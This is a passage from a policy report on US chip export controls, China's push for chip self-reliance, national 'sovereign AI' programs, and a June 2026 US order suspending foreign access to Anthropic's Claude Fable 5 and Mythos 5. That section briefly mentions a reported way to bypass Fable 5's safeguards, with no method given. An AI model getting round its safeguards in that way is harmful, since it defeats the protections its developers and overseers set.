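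Policy on direct sales to China then changed several times. In April 2025 the administration required a license to export Nvidia's H20 chip, which stopped sales. It reversed this decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that such sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Chinese regulators were also concerned about this dependence and discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December, President Trump allowed sales of the much faster H200 to approved customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

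BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into law in January 2026. The policy applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Officials previously denied licenses to export these chips to China by default, but now review each application individually if certain conditions are met.

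Allowing H200 sales to China was a large relaxation. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's best chip, the B300, has 23.6 times the TPP of the best chip exportable under the earlier 2025 limits, but only 3.54 times that of the H200. Per dollar, the B300's advantage falls from 5.16 times to 2.57 times. The decision also shows that Washington had conflicting aims, because selling the H200 helps keep China buying American chips but also gives it compute that Washington wanted to deny it.

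### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The controls also did not cover rented computing power. Since 2009, BIS had held that renting it out was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips in a Malaysian data center even if it could not lawfully import them. It could not avoid the controls by buying the chips for its own subsidiary there, because sales to companies headquartered in China need a license wherever the chips go, as BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance that May.

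An interim rule in force since November 19, 2026 narrows the gap. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipments, and credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The limit applies to one data center or to several networked into a single system. Centers already above it have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a license.

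The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100s or 214 B300s. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for data in which half the numbers are zero, but the rules do not count that.) The B300 performs 14,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of 56,000. Dividing this by 3.54, the ratio in the comparison by Del Sozzo and colleagues, also gives about 15,800 for the H200, which has the same processing performance as the H100.

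The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which have the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100. That cluster is 2.7 times the threshold. But V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, so 760 chips, roughly the threshold, could do the same work in five months instead of two. The rule therefore allows a training run like V3's without a license, though today's largest runs need far more compute.

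The rule also adds license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter files reports, which give officials a little of the information they cannot get from the chips themselves. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, and that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

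US domestic policy is meant to bring more of the chip supply chain under American jurisdiction. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies and a 25 percent tax credit, and barred recipients from expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. TSMC received up to $6.6 billion for factories in Arizona. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted part of Intel's support into a government stake of about 10 percent, a step toward the state ownership at the far end of Hogarth's list. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 put more emphasis on speed, through lighter regulation and faster permits for data centers and power. It also proposed checking the location of exported chips and creating a program to export complete AI systems to friendly countries. American chipmakers still depend on ASML, and a subsidized factory may still send its chips to Taiwan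 for packaging.

### China's self-reliance doctrine

China sought technological self-reliance before the US imposed chip export controls. A 2006 national science plan made "indigenous innovation" a central goal and aimed to cut dependence on foreign technology to 30 percent or less by 2020. Much of the method was Friedrich List's, with state support for young industries and pressure on foreign firms to share their know-how. In 2014 the government created a national investment fund for chips. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in 2015, set a target of 70 percent domestic supply for core components and basic materials by 2025.

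China's progress toward self-reliance in chips was slow. The market researcher IC Insights estimated that factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, produced 12.7 percent of the chips the country used in 2011 and 16.7 percent in 2021. Chinese companies had little reason to buy domestic chips while they could import better ones.

In 2018 Washington briefly barred the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from buying American parts, which nearly put it out of business. Self-reliance was already a goal in China's plans of 2006 and 2015, and the ban made it urgent. Farrell and Newman go somewhat too far in crediting the ban with a major rethink in Beijing about foreign chips. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 treated self-reliance in science and technology as a strategic foundation for national development. The Communist Party's proposals for the current plan, which runs to 2030, called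 for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in core technologies, including chips.

China supports its AI chip producers with subsidies and a guaranteed market. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips. This is a form of infant-industry protection, but China gives up less by it than it would in an open market, because Washington already withholds the best alternatives.

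China has hubs of its own in minerals. Akimitsu finds that China mines 69 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and precision machinery, but processes 90 percent. It also produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors. The higher share in processing suggests that China's position comes mostly from the refineries it built, which other countries could also build in time.

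A mineral chokepoint works by withholding supply. If gallium makes up 0.1 percent of a product's cost, doubling its price raises the cost by only 0.1 percent, but a factory that cannot get any has to stop. China required export licenses for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024. In April 2025 it required export licenses for seven rare earths, and in October it announced its own version of the US foreign direct product rule, with controls on foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths.

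China's October measures helped get a new US rule suspended. The rule had extended export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on the US trade blacklist. After Trump and Xi met at the end of October, the US suspended it from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), and China suspended its new rare earth rules for a year. The exchange is good evidence for the prediction that targeted states would turn hubs against their rivals. It also shows that American controls are now partly negotiable.

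### Do the controls slow China or speed up substitution?

The argument that the controls slow China rests mainly on its limited supply of chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and will fall to 2.2 percent in 2027. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had no obvious reason to credit American policy, said in 2024 that the company's main difficulty was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been the problem.

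Smuggled and rented chips make up part of the shortfall. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its median estimate was 140,000, not far below Kessler's ceiling for Huawei's output in 2025. US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China, and a headline in The Information linked a former Megaspeed executive to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. No comparable figure exists for rented chips, but CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reported growing concern about Chinese use of data centers in Southeast Asia. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* predicted that the November rule would help the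 department answer its critics.

The gap between models looks much smaller than the gap in chips. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated on December 3, 2026 that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best public closed models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Both figures are imperfect comparisons of the two countries because they compare open models with closed ones, and because American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. Usage figures also favor China. Akimitsu reports that Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 percent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, though one platform is a poor sample of worldwide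 use.

The controls could be slowing China even if the gap between the best Chinese and US models is small. A laboratory can train a good model on a few thousand chips, especially if it can use published methods. Serving hundreds of millions of users, or running many experiments at once, takes far more chips. A shortage could therefore limit how widely Chinese companies use AI, and how many ideas they can test, well before it affects their best model's scores.

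There is also evidence for the second claim, that controls speed up substitution. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero, leaving domestic suppliers with customers they had struggled to win. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Chinese companies already make an older generation of high-bandwidth memory and planned to ship a newer one in 2026. They doubt that any gap the controls create will last long, and their main example is the British machinery ban that Lynn and Salzman also cite.

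Huawei's falling share of capacity is consistent with this, because its output can grow while Nvidia's grows faster. A drop from 5.3 to 2.2 percent over two years means that Nvidia's capacity grows by a factor 2.4 times as large as Huawei's. If Huawei doubled its output in that time, Nvidia would have to increase its own almost fivefold.

Export controls can increase China's domestic chip production and still reduce its total compute. Suppose that without controls China would have bought 100 units of foreign compute in a year and made 5 at home, and that with controls it smuggles or rents 20 and makes 15. Domestic production is then three times what it would have been, but total compute is 35 units instead of 105. Whether the policy achieves its aims depends on how long domestic production takes to fill the gap and how much the delay matters.

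Nobody can observe the 100 and the 5 in the example, because there is only one China and no similar country faced the same market without controls. Comparing the years before and after 2022 does not isolate the effect of the controls, because Beijing was already subsidizing chips, Chinese companies stockpiled foreign ones when they expected new restrictions, and demand for AI rose sharply after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Since 2025, Chinese officials have also discouraged purchases that Washington would allow, so a fall in Nvidia's sales in China reflects both governments' decisions. Success at substitution does not prove that the controls caused it, since China became the largest producer of batteries and electric cars without any foreign government cutting off its supply.

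## What countries build and buy as sovereign AI

Countries other than the United States and China buy most of their AI from the same few suppliers, and since 2023 many of their governments have started programs they call sovereign AI. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, did much to spread the phrase. In November 2023 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Paris that every country needed to build its own AI. He repeated the advice at a government summit in Dubai three months later, arguing that a nation's data hold its culture and history and that the nation should turn those data into AI itself.

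*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, puts Nvidia's revenue from sovereign AI at roughly $30 billion, or 14 percent of its total. It counts 25 countries with Nvidia "AI factories", ready-designed data centers that the national telephone company often runs. Nvidia has a good reason to court governments, because its largest customers, the American cloud companies, are designing their own chips, and few governments can do the same.

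Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) sell "sovereign" clouds to keep foreign customers, above all European public bodies, who have begun to look for local alternatives. These clouds differ in who runs them. Sometimes the American company owns and operates everything but keeps the data in the customer's country, and may let the customer hold the encryption keys. Sometimes a local company operates the service with American technology. For example, S3NS, which is majority-owned by the French defense group Thales, uses Google's. Defense and intelligence agencies can buy systems with no connection to the seller's global network.

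Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American company controls, even if the data is stored in another country. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's legal director in France, told French senators under oath that Microsoft could not guarantee that it would never give French data to the US government without French consent.

OpenAI sells access to its models but not ownership of them. Under its OpenAI for Countries program, a government can adapt ChatGPT to local needs and help pay for data centers that run OpenAI's models. The program brings in customers for OpenAI and spreads the cost of its infrastructure.

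The US government also became a promoter in July 2025, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a program for exporting complete American AI systems. Companies form a consortium and offer foreign buyers chips, data centers, models and applications in one package, and federal lenders can help with the financing. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, links such exports to the claim in the AI Action Plan that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. It advises Washington to keep American systems "attractive, scalable, and hard to replace", but governments seeking sovereignty want to avoid suppliers that are hard to replace. Chinese companies have the same commercial interest, and CSET notes that Zhipu AI offers foreign governments "sovereign" infrastructure that combines Chinese models with hardware on the customer's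 own premises.

### Why the definitions conflict

CSET's framework explains much of the confusion about sovereign AI by separating a government's motives from the layers of the AI stack it tries to control. It identifies three motives: security and prosperity (which CSET calls national interest), control over sensitive data and infrastructure (technological sovereignty), and influence through culture and standards (soft power).

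The same purchase can serve one motive but not another. Singapore, whose main motive in CSET's analysis is soft power, funded SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages. The models can represent the region's languages even though Singapore has no advanced AI chips of its own and relies on foreign clouds. France mainly wants to depend less on other countries, which a French-speaking model on an American cloud would not achieve.

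Governments also disagree about how much of a single layer must be domestic. In January 2026 South Korea's science ministry dropped the internet company Naver from a contest to build a national model because it had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen model to process images. Every team in the contest relied on Nvidia chips, which the ministry did not count against them.

### From strategic autonomy to the Technological Sovereignty Package

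The European Union first wrote about "strategic autonomy" in the conclusions of a 2013 leaders' summit, where the term applied to defense. Ursula von der Leyen extended the idea to technology in 2019, before taking office as president of the European Commission, when she called for technological sovereignty in some critical areas. An early attempt, the Franco-German cloud project Gaia-X, admitted the large American cloud companies as members and never produced a rival to them. According to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered, while three foreign companies hold more than 70 percent.

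Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, recommended a cloud and AI law in a 2024 report on European competitiveness. The European Commission proposed one on June 3, 2026, as part of its Technological Sovereignty Package, together with a new chips law, an open-source strategy and a plan for AI in energy. Its *Questions and answers on the Technological Sovereignty Package* defines technological sovereignty as Europe's ability to develop, control and scale critical technologies. This requires more than secure access to several suppliers, since it includes making the technology.

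The Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. It would also require public bodies to assess the risk of foreign control before buying cloud services, and to choose a provider that meets one of four assurance levels. An analysis on the legal website Mondaq lists the levels and the Commission's estimates of the share of public-sector cloud work that would fall under each. The share for level 3 is calculated by subtracting the other shares from the total.

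| Level | Main requirement | Share of public cloud work | Could an American-controlled provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | about 70% | Yes |
| 2 | All staff and equipment in the EU, with protection against foreign data access and sanctions | about 20% | Possibly, after separating its European business |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, except for providers from countries the Commission recognizes | about 9% | Only through a joint venture with an EU partner |
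| 4 | No foreign control of the provider or of its software's development | about 1% | No |

American companies could therefore still compete for about nine-tenths of the work, although level 2 might force them to reorganize. The act would also let public buyers award up to 15 points out of 120 for European research and manufacturing, so a European bid more than 15 points behind on everything else would still lose. According to the law firm Eubelius, member states would also have to aim to award at least a quarter of their cloud and AI purchasing to innovative small and medium-sized firms.

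*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), by Irion with Zuzanna Warso of the advocacy group Open Future, concludes that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build European alternatives. The estimated shares support this conclusion. Many foreign companies, by contrast, consider the proposal discriminatory, according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The act was still a proposal in late November 2026 and is unlikely to be adopted before 2027, according to Mondaq's analysis.

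Chips Act 2.0 would replace a 2023 law that was meant to help raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20 percent by 2030. The share is still below 10 percent. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) attributes this to the law's emphasis on giant factories and neglect of design, packaging, materials and demand from industry. The new act would keep the 2023 law's support for research, its measures to secure supply and its system for monitoring shortages and responding to crises. It would add support for strategic projects, public purchasing of new chip technology and better information about supply chains. Parliament's industry committee is examining the proposal.

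The package's headline sums are much larger than the public money behind them. They are €120 billion for chips, €200 billion for data centers by 2036, €100 billion for cloud, AI and "gigafactories" (very large AI computing centers), and €2 billion for open-source software. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that these are mostly targets for money the Commission hopes to raise by using public funds to attract private investors. The main source of EU money would be a proposed competitiveness fund in the 2028–2034 budget, with roughly €50 billion suggested by the Commission for digital spending. Even if all €50 billion went to the package, it would cover only about an eighth of the total.

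The first Chips Act shows why such targets can be hard to meet. The EU's auditors found in 2025 that the Commission was responsible for only about 5 percent of the €86 billion expected under the act, while the rest depended on member states and companies. That same year, Intel canceled the largest planned factory, in Magdeburg, Germany.

### Five programs compared

| | Money | Mainly domestic layers | Mainly foreign layers | National model |
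|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Targets of €422 billion, mostly not yet public money | Chipmaking machines, older types of chips, some cloud services and models | AI chips, most cloud services | None official; France's Mistral is the closest |
| UK | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit | Public supercomputers, research, safety testing | AI chips, most cloud services | None official |
| India | ₹104 billion (about $1.25 billion) over five years | Language data and models, public computing centers | AI chips, most cloud services | Several, including Sarvam and BharatGen |
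| South Korea | About 10 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI in the 2026 budget | Memory chips, cloud services, models | AI processors, advanced chipmaking machines | Several in competition, including LG's K-EXAONE |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to $10 billion planned by state-owned Humain and the US chip designer AMD | Energy, data centers, Arabic data | AI chips | ALLaM, an Arabic model |

The sums are hard to compare. India's budget averages about $250 million a year over five years, while South Korea's covers a single year and many kinds of AI spending. The EU figure is what the bloc hopes for over the next decade, and the Saudi figure comes from a business plan.

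All five buy their most powerful AI chips from American companies. South Korea comes closest to an exception, because Nvidia cannot build its processors without memory from SK Hynix and Samsung. Saudi Arabia has cheap energy and plenty of money but needs American permission to buy advanced chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. The November 2026 license rule also affects who may rent chips in some countries' own data centers, so having a data center does not free a country from such rules.

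The models often have foreign origins too. Meinhardt and colleagues find that most developers of local-language models adapt American open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. Early versions of ALLaM, for example, started from Meta's Llama 2.

K-EXAONE, which LG's research arm trained from scratch for the Korean contest, is one of the stronger national models. Soon after its release, the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored it 32 on an index of general ability, while the best public models scored about 50. It compares much better with other downloadable models. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions from many subjects, LG reported about 84 percent for K-EXAONE and 85 percent for China's DeepSeek-V3.2, which is nearly three times as large.

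By LG's own figures, K-EXAONE did not outperform DeepSeek in Korean. It scored about 67 percent on questions from Korean professional licensing exams, while DeepSeek scored 72. On a test of Korean grammar and meaning, the two were almost level, at 62 and 63. K-EXAONE beat OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b on both tests. These figures date from the winter of 2025–26, and newer models have since overtaken the ones in the comparison.

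The result weakens the language argument for Korean, which has plenty of online text for foreign companies to train on. It is weaker evidence about languages with little digital text. Nigeria's government worked with the company Awarri on N-ATLAS, an open model for African languages, which large developers have less commercial reason to serve well. For such languages, the main public contribution may be recordings and text that any later model can use. These also do better on Bastable's test than a model that is obsolete within a year.

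### The main criticism, and managed interdependence

The strongest criticism of sovereign AI is aimed at attempts to control every layer of the stack. *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, a Brookings Institution report by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), finds this infeasible for almost any country because the stack has concentrated chokepoints from minerals to models. The report warns that countries may pay for systems that duplicate one another or that nobody uses, and that incompatible national standards could split the market. Some governments could also use domestic AI to control their citizens.

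Tanner and colleagues propose managed interdependence instead. A government first maps what it depends on, layer by layer, and decides which weaknesses it can realistically fix. It then finds more suppliers and partners, and uses technical standards and purchasing contracts to make it possible to switch between suppliers. For instance, a health ministry might accept American chips but keep a downloaded model in reserve and require its software to work with several models.

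Meinhardt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at the products. They find that the large American companies' offerings give buyers more control over data and operations, but often change what buyers depend on without making them independent. A country that builds on Nvidia's software would have to rewrite much of its code to switch to AMD. A country that takes OpenAI's package can't inspect or change the underlying model, and it depends on the plans of both OpenAI and the US government. In 2026, for example, OpenAI shelved its Stargate data center project in Britain.

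Both studies come from institutions that have received money from technology companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC donate to Brookings, and the first four or their subsidiaries also fund CEPS, the Brussels think tank that took part in the report. Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the survey's four authors is a consultant to Google. The institutions say that donors do not influence their findings. The advice to accept some foreign dependence suits these companies, but the finding that their "sovereign" products leave buyers dependent does not. The case against controlling the whole stack also relies on market shares that anyone can check.

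### The defense, and the Fable 5 cutoff

Defenders of sovereign AI reply that suppliers and their governments do withhold technology. For example, US export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Defenders also argue that partial control is worth having because it can keep services running during a cutoff and give a country something to bargain with. This would make the country less like the dependent states in Hogarth's essay.

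On June 12, 2026, nine days after the Commission presented its package, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its new models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately. It believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it considered this bypass minor. The government lifted the order on June 30, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

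The case confirms that a government can withdraw a model overnight, and foreign customers had no say in the decision. It is a less clear example of one country cutting off others, because American users lost access too. The difference in treatment lasted longer for Mythos 5, which MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported as cleared for release to US organizations.

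Most products sold as sovereign AI would not have helped. Fable 5 ran on Anthropic's systems and its weights were not public, so a European customer could have kept all its data in a level 4 cloud and still lost the model. A second supplier would have been enough for many users, and Anthropic's older models remained available. The Lithuanian website Res Publica reported that the large European companies Siemens, Renault and Orange discussed combining American, Chinese and European models for this reason at a conference in Paris that month.

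Having two suppliers protects a customer much less if one government can stop both. Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year. The chance that both fail is 0.25 percent if the failures are independent, but it stays near 5 percent if the only likely cause is an order from Washington that covers both. This was a realistic worry in June because the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported.

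An open-weight model on a machine the customer controls would have kept working whatever Washington ordered, though the customer would have given up some quality. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, judges that Mistral's models do not compete with the best, and that adopting Chinese ones replaces one dependence with another. A Chinese developer could stop releasing new versions, but nobody can take back a copy that a customer already has. The think tank counts this as a danger, because it means nobody can recall an unsafe model.

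European companies were still resisting calls to buy local during the suspension, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. But one of its examples, a partnership between Thales and Google Cloud, dates from May, so it does not show how companies reacted to the cutoff. A service that could wait 19 days turned out not to need an expensive backup. However, customers did not know in June how long the cutoff would last, and a hospital or a power grid could not have waited.

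The case does not support the claim about bargaining power. Europe owned data centers and had its own models in June 2026, but neither gave it a way to press Washington to restore access. China's rare earth controls helped get an American rule suspended in 2025 because American industry needed the metals. Europe's nearest equivalent is ASML's chipmaking machines, but a threat to withhold them would be hard to carry out because they contain American parts, which give Washington some control over their export, and because they make the chips that Europe's data centers need.
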